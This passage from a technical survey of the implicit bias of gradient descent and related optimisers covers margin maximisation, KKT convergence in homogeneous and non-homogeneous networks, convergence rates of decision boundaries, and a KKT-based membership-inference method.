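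Crawshaw and Liu also proved a lower bound that matches their upper bound up to a logarithmic factor. One of their hard datasets has a single example at $(\gamma, -\gamma)$ and $n-1$ copies of $(\gamma, \sqrt{1-\gamma^2})$, all labelled $+1$. The copies dominate the first step, which leaves the single example badly misclassified. Later steps correct this error slowly because the single example has only $1/n$ of the total weight. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the correction takes about 2,200 steps for any large $\eta$, because the error and the corrections both scale with $\eta$.

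They conjectured that the oscillation time stays bounded in higher dimensions too. In a random search over datasets with up to 128 dimensions, they found no case longer than about 60 steps. Wen, Wen and Teng (2026), in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*, disproved the conjecture. For a fixed number of examples and a fixed, small enough margin, they showed that the longest possible oscillation grows in proportion to

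$$(\log \eta)^{\min(n-2,\; d-2)}.$$

In their construction, different examples dominate the gradient at different times. An example that contributes almost nothing now can drift back towards the boundary as the others change the weights, and each additional example and dimension allows another layer of this repetition. The bound is for the worst dataset, which may differ for each $\eta$, so it is consistent with the results of the random search.

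Even so, logarithmic growth is far slower than the linear growth that the 2024 bound allowed. With $k = \min(n-2, d-2) \ge 1$ and a planned run of $T$ steps, Wen and colleagues set $\eta = e^{aT^{1/k}}$ and guarantee a final loss of at most $\frac{C}{T}e^{-aT^{1/k}}$, where $C$ and the small constant $a$ depend on $n$ and $\gamma$. The guarantee is strong for three examples but weak for realistic datasets. With 256 examples in 784 dimensions, $k$ is 254, and $T^{1/k}$ is only about 1.06 after a million steps.

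Gradient descent can converge quickly without the loss oscillating. Kale, Marion and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression*, proposed a growing step size that keeps $\eta_t$ below one over the current loss, so the loss never rises. They proved that the loss is at most $C t^{2/3} e^{-ct^{1/3}}$, where $C$ and $c$ depend on $\gamma$ and the starting point. This bound is a stretched exponential, which decays more slowly than the $e^{-ct}$ usually meant by "exponential convergence". The schedule also requires knowing $\gamma$ in advance, and the step size grows slowly at first, taking roughly 24,000 steps to exceed 8 when $\gamma = 0.1$. After a million steps, however, their bound on the loss is about $10^{-8}$, while the same argument with a constant step of 1.44 gives 0.0065.

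For stochastic gradient descent, which uses one random example per step, Kale and colleagues set the step size to the smaller of $1/\varepsilon$ and the reciprocal of that example's loss. The expected number of steps to reach loss $\varepsilon$ is then at most $\frac{2n}{\gamma^2}\ln^2(4n/\varepsilon)$.

These guarantees for large and growing steps cover the loss but not the direction of the weights. According to Wen and colleagues, Jingfeng Wu and colleagues addressed the direction in a 2023 paper, extending the maximum-margin result to any constant step size under additional assumptions.

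### The norm of the step sets the margin

Gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest per unit of Euclidean length. Steepest descent allows any norm. It moves along the vector $v$ with $\|v\| = 1$ that minimises $\nabla L \cdot v$. Three norms give familiar methods:

- The Euclidean norm $\ell_2$ gives gradient descent.
- The $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of absolute values, gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient entry.
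- The $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest absolute value, gives sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount.

Boosting is a form of coordinate descent. Each entry of the input is the vote of a simple classifier, and each round adds weight to one of the votes.

For the exponential loss on separable data, a short argument shows that steepest descent maximises the margin in its own norm. Write $z_i = y_i x_i$, and let $\gamma$ now be the largest value of $\min_i u \cdot z_i$ over all $u$ with $\|u\| = 1$. Consider the flow that moves at unit speed in this norm. Since $v$ lowers the loss at least as fast as the best $u$ does,

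$$-\frac{dL}{dt} = -\nabla L \cdot v \;\ge\; -\nabla L \cdot u = \sum_i e^{-w \cdot z_i}\, u \cdot z_i \;\ge\; \gamma L.$$

Hence $L(t) \le L(0)e^{-\gamma t}$. No single example can contribute more than the total loss, so every margin is at least $\gamma t - \log L(0)$. Meanwhile $\|w(t)\|$ is at most $\|w(0)\| + t$. The normalised margin is therefore at least

$$\frac{\gamma t - \log L(0)}{t + \|w(0)\|}$$

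once the numerator is positive. This tends to $\gamma$, the largest possible value. Nacson and colleagues proved a version with finite steps, with the same $\log t/\sqrt t$ rate for every norm.

To find the maximum-margin directions for $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, minimise the chosen norm subject to $2w_1 \ge 1$ and $w_2 \ge 1$. The $\ell_1$ solution is $(0.5, 1)$, the same as the Euclidean one. The $\ell_\infty$ problem has many solutions. Its smallest possible norm is 1, and every $(w_1, 1)$ with $w_1$ between 0.5 and 1 achieves it. Sign descent from zero picks $(1,1)$ from this range, since it always increases both weights equally. A single training example at $(2,1)$ distinguishes all three norms:

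| Norm | Method | Limit for $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$ | Limit for $(2,1)$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | Coordinate descent | $(1,2)$ | $(1,0)$ |
| $\ell_2$ | Gradient descent | $(1,2)$ | $(2,1)$ |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Sign descent | $(1,1)$, one of many maximisers | $(1,1)$ |

The choice of method can affect predictions. After training on $(2,1)$ alone, the first two methods classify the input $(1,-1.5)$ as positive, while sign descent classifies it as negative.

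### Adam, Muon and mirror flow

Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If the gradient changes slowly, this ratio is close to $+1$ or $-1$, so Adam behaves much like sign descent. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each weight matrix as a whole and sets all the nonzero singular values of its averaged gradient to 1, turning $\mathrm{diag}(3, 0.1)$ into $\mathrm{diag}(1,1)$. This is steepest descent with momentum in the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector.

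*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends margin results for these optimisers from linear models to homogeneous networks. Adam's limit direction is a KKT point of the $\ell_\infty$ margin problem. Muon's is a KKT point of the margin problem defined by the largest spectral norm among the layers. People often use Muon for the matrices and Adam for the remaining weights. The limit then depends on a combined norm that includes the ratio of the two learning rates, so tuning that ratio changes the limit as well as the speed of training.

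The theorems apply to continuous-time versions of the optimisers and make several assumptions:

- The model is smooth as well as homogeneous. Squared ReLU units qualify, but ordinary ReLU units need a further assumption.
- The learning rate falls faster than $t^{1/D - 1}$ for a model of order $D$, but slowly enough that its total over time is infinite. For Adam it also never increases.
- The weights converge in direction, to a limit with a positive margin.
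- Adam runs without its stability constant, the small number that normally prevents division by zero.

Omitting Adam's stability constant matters for very long runs. Once the gradients are much smaller than this constant, Adam's denominator barely changes and its steps resemble those of gradient descent. Gronich and Vardi cite an earlier analysis that kept the constant, left out momentum, and found a bias towards the Euclidean margin. They omit the constant because it is usually negligible throughout real training.

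They tested the theory on two-layer networks that classify 2,048 MNIST digits as odd or even, training ten seeds per optimiser to a loss of $10^{-8}$. Normalised gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin, and Muon reached the largest spectral margin. Sign descent with momentum reached the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin, followed by Adam. The same pattern appeared with ordinary ReLU.

Gronich and Vardi report a cosine above 0.99 between the final weights and those at every point in the second half of training, as evidence that the weights converge in direction. This is weak evidence when convergence is slow. In the earlier logistic run with 1,000 copies of $(2,0)$, the direction turns by only about half a degree between $t = 500{,}000$ and $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ and is still 12 degrees from its limit.

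Mirror flow changes the speed of each weight according to its current size. It chooses a convex function $R$, the potential, and follows

$$\frac{d}{dt}\nabla R(w) = -\nabla L(w).$$

Setting $R(w) = \tfrac12\|w\|^2$ recovers gradient flow. With the hyperbolic entropy potential, each weight $w_j$ moves at $\sqrt{w_j^2 + \lambda}$ times its usual speed, where $\lambda > 0$ is a constant. Large weights therefore grow faster, which favours solutions with few large weights. Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that the limit direction under hyperbolic entropy is a KKT point of the $\ell_1$ margin problem. A second potential, $\frac1p\|w\|_p^p + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ with $p \ge 2$, slows down large weights and leads to the $\ell_p$ margin. Their theorems cover ReLU networks but assume the exponential loss and that the total loss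 drops below 1 at some point in training.

Jacobs and Montúfar trained two-layer networks with 100 hidden units on a small synthetic task until the loss was below $10^{-50}$, increasing the step size as the loss fell. With hyperbolic entropy, the $\ell_1$ margin was $3.31 \times 10^{-5}$, about 18 times that of gradient descent. With the $p = 3$ potential, the $\ell_3$ margin was $1.76 \times 10^{-3}$, compared with $1.34 \times 10^{-3}$ for gradient descent.

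The effect on accuracy was much smaller. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network reached 81.96% validation accuracy with hyperbolic entropy and 81.26% with gradient descent. Both figures are averages over three seeds at the best settings found in a search, and the hyperbolic entropy result had a spread of 0.41 points. The gap is too small to say much about which margin is better.

### Stopping at the same loss

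A faster method may reach a given loss sooner but be no closer to its limit direction. The table compares four methods on $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, all starting from zero and stopping when the summed loss is about $10^{-6}$. All the methods use the exponential loss except the third, which uses the logistic loss.

| Method | Steps | Angle to its own limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, step 1 | about 1,000,000 | 2.3° |
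| Normalised gradient descent | about 90 | 2.3° |
| Gradient descent, step 28 | 1 | 37° |
| Sign descent, step 0.1 | about 140 | 0° |

With small steps, normalising the gradient changes how quickly the weights move but not the path they follow. The normalised and plain runs therefore have nearly the same weights and make the same predictions at equal loss. After the same number of steps, the normalised run is closer to the limit direction. At 90 steps, it is 2.3 degrees away, compared with 7.0 degrees for the plain run.

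The single large step lands at $(28, 14)$, where the loss is already $8 \times 10^{-7}$. It reaches the stopping loss soonest, but its direction is much further from the limit because it follows only the first gradient. Training longer barely helps because the gradient is now tiny. After another million steps of the same size, the direction is still 32 degrees from $(1,2)$.

Changing the optimiser changes the path and can change the limit. On the single example $(2,1)$, starting from zero, sign descent points along its own limit from the first step, so it is 18 degrees from the Euclidean limit at any stopping time. With hyperbolic entropy, the angle between the weights and the $\ell_1$ limit $(1,0)$ at a fixed loss depends on $\lambda$. At an exponential loss of $10^{-6}$, the angle is 1.5 degrees with $\lambda = 0.0001$, 15 degrees with $\lambda = 1$, and 26 degrees with $\lambda = 100$.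 In the last case, the weights are less than one degree from the gradient descent direction.

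## Deep homogeneous networks

For a deep network, the maximum-margin problem is not convex and can have many KKT points, so the argument for logistic regression does not carry over. Lyu and Li instead used homogeneity to prove that once a homogeneous network fits its training data well enough, a smoothed version of its normalised margin never decreases.

### The smoothed margin

The theorem has three assumptions:

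- The model is homogeneous of some order $D$.
- The loss has an exponential tail.
- At some time $t_0$, the total loss is below a threshold that forces zero training error. The threshold is 1 for the summed exponential loss and $\ln 2$ for the summed logistic loss.

It does not matter how training reached the threshold, how wide the network is, or what its initial weights were.

The proof is short for gradient flow on the summed exponential loss. Write $m_i(w) = y_i f(x_i)$ for the margin on example $i$, so that $L = \sum_i e^{-m_i}$. The smoothed margin is

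$$\tilde\gamma(w) = \frac{\log(1/L(w))}{\|w\|^D}.$$

The sum $L$ is at least its largest term and at most $n$ times that term, so $\log(1/L)$ is either equal to the smallest $m_i$ or smaller than it by no more than $\log n$. The smoothed margin is therefore below the normalised margin by at most $\log n / \|w\|^D$, which tends to zero as the weights grow.

Homogeneity enters through Euler's identity. Differentiating $m_i(cw) = c^D m_i(w)$ with respect to $c$ and setting $c = 1$ gives

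$$w \cdot \nabla m_i(w) = D\, m_i(w).$$

Gradient flow moves $w$ along $-\nabla L = \sum_i e^{-m_i} \nabla m_i$. Let $s = w \cdot (-\nabla L)$, which is the rate at which $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$ grows. Euler's identity gives

$$s = D \sum_i e^{-m_i} m_i \;\ge\; D\, L \log(1/L).$$

The inequality holds because each term $e^{-m_i}$ is at most $L$, so every $m_i$ is at least $\log(1/L)$. The right-hand side is positive whenever $L < 1$, so the weights keep growing from $t_0$ on.

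The loss falls at the rate $\|\nabla L\|^2$, and $\log\|w\|$ grows at the rate $s/\|w\|^2$. Therefore

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\tilde\gamma = \frac{\|\nabla L\|^2}{L\log(1/L)} - \frac{D s}{\|w\|^2}.$$

The lower bound on $s$ means $1/(L \log(1/L)) \ge D/s$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives $s \le \|w\|\,\|\nabla L\|$, so $\|\nabla L\|^2 \ge s^2/\|w\|^2$. Multiplying the two bounds shows that the first fraction is at least $Ds/\|w\|^2$, which is the term subtracted in the formula. So $\tilde\gamma$ never decreases. It can stay constant only while the gradient is parallel to $w$, in which case the direction of $w$ is also constant.

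The normalised margin can fall for a while. On the earlier dataset, with 1,000 copies of $(2,0)$ and one of $(0,1)$, gradient flow started at $w = (5, 10)$ is exactly along the maximum-margin direction, but the copies dominate the gradient and pull $w$ away from it. By $t = 100$ the normalised margin has dropped from 0.894 to 0.839, while the smoothed margin has risen from 0.28 to 0.51. The two margins can differ substantially in practice. With 50,000 examples and a summed loss of 0.01, $\log(1/L)$ is 4.6, but the smallest margin could be anywhere from 4.6 to 15.4.

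Lyu and Li proved a similar result for gradient descent with finite steps, using a slightly different smoothed margin. Their result requires small enough steps and a network that is twice continuously differentiable in its weights, which excludes ordinary ReLU units. Gronich and Vardi used a smoothed margin with other norms for their results on Adam and Muon.

### How fast the weights grow

The same argument gives the rates. From $t_0$ on, $\tilde\gamma$ stays between its value at $t_0$ and a finite maximum, so $\log(1/L)$ and $\|w\|^D$ are proportional up to constants. The gradient of each $m_i$ has length at most a constant times $\|w\|^{D-1}$, so $\|\nabla L\|$ is at most of order $L\,\|w\|^{D-1}$. The Cauchy-Schwarz step provides a matching lower bound. Since the loss falls at the rate $\|\nabla L\|^2$,

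$$-\frac{dL}{dt} \;\asymp\; L^2 \left(\log \tfrac1L\right)^{2 - 2/D},$$

where $\asymp$ means equal up to constant factors. Solving this gives

$$L(t) \asymp \frac{1}{t\,(\log t)^{2-2/D}}, \qquad \|w(t)\| \asymp (\log t)^{1/D}.$$

For $D = 1$ these are the rates for logistic regression. Weights grow more slowly in deeper networks. Ignoring constants, the norm doubles between $t = 10^3$ and $t = 10^{12}$ when $D = 2$, but grows by only 15% when $D = 10$. The outputs grow like $\log t$ at any depth, because they scale with $\|w\|^D$.

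### From limit points to a limit

The proof of monotonicity discards some information. Keeping it, and using $\tau = \log\|w\|$ in place of time, gives

$$\frac{d\log\tilde\gamma}{d\tau} \;\ge\; D\left\|\frac{d\hat u}{d\tau}\right\|^2, \qquad \hat u = \frac{w}{\|w\|}.$$

The left side has a finite integral, because $\tilde\gamma$ is bounded. So there must be arbitrarily late moments at which the direction $\hat u$ barely moves. At such moments $-\nabla L$ is nearly parallel to $w$, which makes $w$ nearly a positive combination of the gradients $\nabla m_i$, with most of the weight on the examples with the smallest margins. These are approximately the KKT conditions for

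$$\min_w \tfrac12\|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad m_i(w) \ge 1 \ \text{for all } i.$$

Lyu and Li used this to prove that every limit point of $w/\|w\|$ lies along the direction of a KKT point. A limit point is a direction that the run keeps returning to, ever more closely. They also bounded how long a run can take to reach an approximate KKT point. For error $\varepsilon$, $\log\|w\|$ may have to grow by an amount of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. Since $\log t$ grows like $\|w\|^D$, the resulting bound on $t$ is doubly exponential in $1/\varepsilon^2$. Real runs may be much faster, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

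A run can have many limit points. If $\hat u$ moved at speed $1/\tau$, its squared speed would have a finite integral, but it would travel an infinite distance. Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function that produces this kind of motion, with the direction circling forever.

Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out for practically all homogeneous networks. They assumed that the output is a definable function of the weights. Definable functions include polynomials, exponentials, maxima and their compositions, but exclude functions that oscillate infinitely often. Let $a$ be the limit of $\tilde\gamma$ and $\zeta(t)$ the distance that $\hat u$ has travelled by time $t$. Ji and Telgarsky showed that an increasing function $\Psi$ exists, with $\Psi(0) = 0$, such that late in training

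$$\frac{d\zeta}{dt} \;\le\; -c\,\frac{d}{dt}\Psi(a - \tilde\gamma(t))$$

for some constant $c > 0$. Integrating from a late time $t_1$ shows that $\hat u$ has at most $c\,\Psi(a - \tilde\gamma(t_1))$ left to travel. A path of finite length has an end point, so the direction converges.

The normalised margin of every training example therefore converges, not just the smallest one. If the network's gradients are also locally Lipschitz (roughly, they have no jumps), $-\nabla L$ converges to the same direction as $w$. The proof does not identify $\Psi$, so it gives no convergence rate.

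Ji and Telgarsky's experiments show why the rate matters. They trained a network with 10,000 hidden units on a small synthetic dataset, and its decision regions kept changing well after it first classified every example correctly. On CIFAR-10, they plotted the normalised margin of every training image for a homogeneous version of AlexNet and for a DenseNet. The theorem does not cover the DenseNet, which has skip connections and biases, but the margins appeared to settle in both networks. The margins were plotted against $\log(n/L)$, which grows roughly like $\log t$, so slow drift would be easier to see than on a plot against steps.

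### What a KKT point guarantees

A KKT point of the margin problem satisfies

$$w = \sum_i \lambda_i \nabla m_i(w), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad m_i(w) \ge 1, \qquad \lambda_i = 0 \ \text{ whenever } \ m_i(w) > 1.$$

For a linear classifier, $\nabla m_i = y_i x_i$ and these are the conditions for the support vector machine. In a deep network, $\nabla m_i$ depends on $w$. For smooth networks, Lyu and Li interpreted the limit as the maximum-margin direction of a linear model whose fixed features are the gradients of $f$ at the limit. The limit thus has the largest margin possible with the features that training produced, but other features might allow a larger one.

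Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, gave a small example in which the limit is not even a local optimum. The network has two hidden ReLU units:

$$f(x) = a_1 \max(0, u_1 \cdot x) + a_2 \max(0, u_2 \cdot x).$$

The training inputs are $(1, \tfrac14)$ and $(-1, \tfrac14)$, both with label $+1$. Suppose training starts with $a_1 > 0$, $u_1$ has a positive product with both inputs, and $u_2$ has a negative product with both. The gradient for $u_2$ and $a_2$ is then zero, so they never change. Since $u_1$ and $a_1$ grow without bound, the unused unit's share of the weight vector shrinks to zero. The limit, rescaled to margin 1, is $u_1 = (0, 2)$, $a_1 = 2$, $u_2 = (0,0)$, $a_2 = 0$, with squared length 8.

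A solution that uses both units would have a smaller squared length. On its own, $u_1$ has to point straight up, where each input has a component of only $\tfrac14$. If the unused unit supplies a small amount $\delta$ of the output on $(-1, \tfrac14)$, then $u_1$ can tilt towards $(1, \tfrac14)$ and shrink. This reduces the squared length by about $4\delta$, while the other unit adds only about $1.94\delta$. At the global optimum each unit handles one example, and the squared length is 3.88. The network has order 2, so its normalised margin is one over the squared length. Gradient flow therefore ends at a margin of 0.125, although 0.258 is possible.

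Other seeds reach the global optimum on the same data, for example when $a_1$ and $a_2$ start positive and each unit starts active on only one example, a different one for each unit. If the initial weights are drawn from a zero-mean isotropic Gaussian, the bad start has a probability of about 0.6%, including the case where the units swap roles. Two seeds can therefore have different limits, and longer training will not bring them together. In logistic regression, by contrast, the difference between seeds always vanishes eventually.

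Vardi and colleagues note that the shortfall can be arbitrarily large. With inputs $(\pm 1, h)$ and small $h$, the limit's margin is too small by a factor of about $1/(2h)$. However, the bad start also becomes rarer as $h$ shrinks, since its probability is about $(h/\pi)^2$.

Unused units are not the only cause. Vardi and colleagues found a network with four ReLU units, all with non-zero weights in the limit, that also misses every local optimum. They worked out what gradient flow guarantees for several types of network without biases:

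| Network, and condition on the limit | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Linear, fully connected, any depth | Global optimum |
| Linear, two layers, no shared weights, every hidden unit has non-zero weights | Global optimum |
| ReLU, two layers, no shared weights, no hidden unit has input exactly zero on a training example | Local optimum, possibly not global |
| ReLU, two layers, fully connected, no extra condition | Possibly not even a local optimum |
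| Linear or ReLU, two layers, convolutional | Possibly not even a local optimum |
| Linear or ReLU, three or more layers, sparse connections | Possibly not even a local optimum |

The shortfall comes from the path gradient descent follows. According to Lyu and Li, Wei and colleagues proved in 2019 that for homogeneous networks, the global minimum of the loss plus a weight-decay penalty approaches the maximum-margin direction as the penalty goes to zero. But training is not guaranteed to find that global minimum.

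A KKT point can still have low test error. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (2023) identifies settings in which every KKT point of a two-layer network generalises well, even when a constant fraction of the training labels are random. For clustered data, *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) derives low test error from the structure that the KKT conditions impose on a ReLU network's weights. In such settings, runs from different seeds would all have low test error, even if they converged to different KKT points. But *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) cites the second paper as evidence that KKT points can be far from optimal in robustness, measured as the distance from the training examples to the decision boundary.

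### Skip connections and smooth activations

Most networks in use are not homogeneous. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, extended the theory to networks that satisfy Euler's identity approximately. Their main condition is

$$\left| w \cdot \nabla f(x) - D f(x) \right| \le p'(\|w\|),$$

where $p$ is a polynomial of degree at most $D$ with non-negative coefficients, and $p'$ is its derivative. The error may therefore grow with the weights, but more slowly than $\|w\|^D$. They also bound the size of the output and its gradient.

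For example, a two-layer ReLU network with an output bias $b$ satisfies the condition with $D = 2$, because the left-hand side is $|b|$, which is at most $\|w\|$. Skip connections and smooth activations such as GELU and softplus also satisfy it. Normalisation layers and softmax attention do not satisfy it, so the theorem excludes standard transformers and the usual ResNets with batch normalisation.

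The network must also fit the data more closely than before. For the summed exponential loss, the requirement changes from $L < 1$ to

$$L < e^{-p_a(\|w\|)}$$

at some time, where $p_a$ is a polynomial of degree at most $D-1$ that depends on $p$. In the example with an output bias, one can take $p_a(\|w\|) = \|w\|$. Weights of length 5 then require a loss below 0.007, and weights of length 10 require a loss below 0.00005. This is less strict than it looks, because $\log(1/L)$ grows like $\|w\|^2$ if the normalised margin stays above a positive constant, and so eventually exceeds $\|w\|$. Cai and colleagues proved that one small network with skip connections meets the requirement when training starts from zero on symmetric, linearly separable data.

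From then on the proof resembles that of Lyu and Li. The quantity that keeps increasing is

$$\frac{\log(1/L) - p_a(\|w\|)}{\|w\|^D}.$$

The rates for the loss and the norm are the same as for homogeneous networks, and the direction of $w$ converges. If $f$ is also smooth enough, the limit is a KKT point for the network's homogenisation,

$$f_H(x; w) = \lim_{r \to \infty} \frac{f(x; rw)}{r^D}.$$

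The results extend to gradient descent with any fixed step size $\eta$, provided that the network is twice differentiable and the loss falls to a level at most proportional to $1/\eta$.

Homogenisation keeps only the part of the output that grows fastest with the weights. It removes the output bias in the example and the skip connections in a residual network. But the weights of a deep network approach this limit extremely slowly. Without batch normalisation, ResNet-18 has approximate order 18. If its weight norm grew exactly like $(\log t)^{1/18}$, doubling the norm would require multiplying $\log t$ by 262,144. If the skip connections matter when the network first fits the data, they will still matter when any realistic run stops.

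### How fast the decision boundary converges

The slow growth of the weights does not by itself make the decision boundary of a non-linear network slow to converge. Biases and changes in which units are active could in principle move the boundary quickly. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved that this does not happen in a network with two hidden units and a one-dimensional input:

$$f(x) = \max(0, w_1 x + b_1) - \max(0, w_2 x + b_2).$$

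The training examples are $x = -1$ with label $-1$ and $x = 1$ with label $+1$. The only KKT point, up to scale, places the boundary at 0, which is the largest possible distance, 1, from both examples. For almost every starting point with an average exponential loss below 0.5, and any step size up to 0.5, the gap to that distance shrinks at exactly the rate $1/\log t$.

The cause is a conserved quantity. Eventually each unit is active on only one of the examples. Every update then changes $w_1$ and $b_1$ by the same amount, so $w_1 - b_1$ stays constant. Similarly, $w_2 + b_2$ stays constant, because one rises as the other falls. The boundary is at

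$$x^* = \frac{b_2 - b_1}{w_1 - w_2}.$$

The numerator converges to half the sum of the two conserved quantities, which is non-zero for almost every seed. The denominator grows like $\log t$.

For example, suppose gradient flow starts with $w_1 = 2$, $w_2 = -1$ and both biases at zero. The boundary starts at 0, the best possible position, and training moves it as far as about 0.086 near $t = 22$. It then returns slowly, to 0.059 at $t = 10^3$, 0.033 at $t = 10^6$ and 0.017 at $t = 10^{12}$. A seed that starts with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -2$ gives the mirror image, so at $t = 10^6$ the two classifiers assign different labels to every input between $-0.033$ and $0.033$.

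Smorodinsky and colleagues also ran 10,000 seeds with a standard Gaussian initialisation and zero biases. The 2,368 runs that fit the data were those that started with $w_1$ positive and $w_2$ negative. In about 10% of these, the numerator tends to a limit with absolute value at least 1. Getting the boundary within 0.01 of its limit would then take more than $10^{40}$ steps.

They call the rate "prohibitively slow" and argue that larger networks are unlikely to do better. That is true of reaching the exact optimum, but most runs in this example get close to it much earlier. The median size of the numerator is about 0.38, so the boundary is roughly 0.025 from its limit at $t = 10^6$. Whether the remaining gap matters depends on how many test inputs lie that close to the boundary.

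In a different small network, the starting point does not affect the late boundary at all. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, studied the inputs $-1$, 0 and 1 with labels $+1$, $-1$ and $+1$, which no linear classifier separates. The network is

$$f(x) = \max(0, wx + b) + \max(0, -wx + b) + g.$$

If training with a constant step $\eta$ on the summed logistic loss keeps $|w| > |b|$, then

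$$(|w|, b, g) = (2, 0, -1)\log(\eta t) + (-\log 3,\, 0,\, \log 3) + o(1),$$

where $o(1)$ stands for terms that vanish as $t$ grows. The loss is close to $5/(\eta t)$. The limit direction is $(2, 0, -1)$, which places the boundary at $|x| = \tfrac12$. At $\eta t = 10^6$ the boundary is still at about 0.479, so convergence is again logarithmic, but the gap is essentially the same for every seed whose run satisfies the condition.

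The difference comes from how many directions the gradients can span. Smorodinsky and colleagues' network has four trainable parameters, and training on two examples leaves two combinations of them fixed. Nguyen and colleagues' network has three trainable parameters, and its middle example gives one gradient direction when $b$ is positive and another when $b$ is negative. Together with the direction that the outer examples share, these span the whole three-dimensional parameter space, so no trace of the starting point is permanent.

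Seeds can still differ in whether training succeeds. If $b$ falls to $-|w|$ or below, both hidden units are inactive on every training example, and the loss never drops below 1.9.

The step size $\eta$ appears only in the product $\eta t$. A larger constant step size therefore brings the weights closer to the limit after a given number of steps, but no closer at a given loss late in training. Nguyen and colleagues also tried step sizes proportional to $|w|$, which grow without bound. These lower the loss to order $1/(t\log t)$, a modest improvement over $1/t$.

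### Do trained networks satisfy the KKT equations?

If a trained network is close to a KKT point, its weights are approximately a combination of training-example gradients. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) used this in *ImpMIA* to guess which images a network was trained on. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on 25,000 images each. For each image in a pool of 80,000 that included the training set, they computed the gradient of the gap between the correct class's output and the highest other output. They then looked for coefficients $\lambda_i$ that make the weighted sum of these gradients match the network's weights, and treated a large $\lambda_i$ as a sign that image $i$ was in the training set.

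The coefficients help identify training images. At a threshold that wrongly flags 0.01% of images outside the training set, the method found 2.76% of the training images on CIFAR-10 and 14.86% on CIFAR-100. The best competing method found 0.55% and 7.90% without information about how the network was trained. Low detection rates are compatible with the theory, since examples beyond the margin should have coefficient zero. Over all thresholds together, though, the method was no better on CIFAR-10 than using the size of each image's loss gradient.

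This success has at least two other possible explanations. First, the weights are the starting point plus a sum of training gradients from earlier steps, and images outside the training set contribute nothing to that sum. Current training gradients could therefore match the weights better than other gradients do, even far from any KKT point. Second, training also used weight decay. At any stationary point of the loss plus a penalty $\tfrac{c}{2}\|w\|^2$, the weights equal $-\nabla L/c$, which is a combination of training gradients even without implicit bias. Golbari and colleagues note that weight decay leads to the same equations.

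Stronger evidence comes from smaller networks. According to Golbari and colleagues, Haim and colleagues used the KKT equations in 2022 to recover dozens of nearly pixel-perfect training images from a network's weights. Such reconstructions have so far worked only for simple networks trained on up to a few thousand examples.

A more direct test would measure the angle between $w$ and $-\nabla L$ in a network trained without weight decay. Ji and Telgarsky's alignment result implies that this angle tends to zero under gradient flow if the network is homogeneous and its gradients are locally Lipschitz. Even when the angle is fairly small, $w$ may still be some way from its limit direction. In the logistic run from zero with 1,000 copies of $(2,0)$, the angle at $t = 10^6$ is 12 degrees, so its cosine is 0.98. The gradient already points almost exactly along the limit direction by then, so $w$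 still has to turn about 12 degrees.

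## A convolutional linear classifier stopped at zero hinge loss

For most networks, nobody can compute the limit direction before training. Wu and colleagues studied a convolutional network simple enough that they could compute this direction with one factorisation of a matrix built from the training data. They trained the network on the hinge loss, so each run ended at zero loss, and compared the limit direction with the points where runs from different seeds stopped.

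### Two models of the same functions

The inputs are one-dimensional images with $d$ pixels, nearly all of them zero. Wu and colleagues used three tasks:

- In the classification task, one pixel is $+1$ (object A) or $-1$ (object B), and the label is the same number. There are $2d$ possible inputs.
- In the first-person control task, one pixel is 1. The label is $-1$ if that pixel lies in the left half of the image and $+1$ if it lies in the right half, as for a robot that must turn towards an object. There are $d$ possible inputs.
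- In the third-person control task, one pixel is $+1$ (a target) and another is $-1$ (a robot arm). The label is the direction in which the arm must move to reach the target. There are $d(d-1)$ possible inputs.

Each task has a linear classifier that solves it perfectly. For example, equal positive weights on all pixels solve the first task, and weights that increase from left to right solve the third.

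The first model is an ordinary linear classifier with one weight per pixel. The second adds a convolutional layer, in which a filter of $k$ weights slides along the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. An output layer then combines these sums:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} b_i \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\, x_{i+j-1}.$$

Here $a$ is the filter, $b$ is the output layer, and pixels beyond the edge count as zero. With no nonlinearity between the layers, $f$ is still linear in $x$, and its weight on pixel $l$ is

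$$\beta_l = \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\, b_{l-j+1}.$$

Setting $a = (1, 0, \dots, 0)$ makes $\beta$ equal to $b$, so the convolutional model can represent exactly the linear classifiers. The two models therefore have the same capacity, so any difference in test error must come from training. With $d = 100$ and $k = 5$, Wu and colleagues found that the convolutional model did better on all three tasks. Replacing the convolution with a fully connected layer gave no such advantage.

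The classification task makes the weakness of the one-layer model easy to see. Multiplying an input by its label always gives a vector with a single 1, so each training example changes the weight of one pixel. The weights of unseen pixels keep their random starting values, and each has the right sign half the time. If the training set consists of $n$ random draws with replacement, the expected error is

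$$\tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac1d\right)^n = \tfrac12 (0.99)^{30} \approx 37\%$$

for $d = 100$ and $n = 30$. Longer training does not help, because the unseen weights never move. Nor would reaching the maximum-margin direction, which has weight zero on every unseen pixel.

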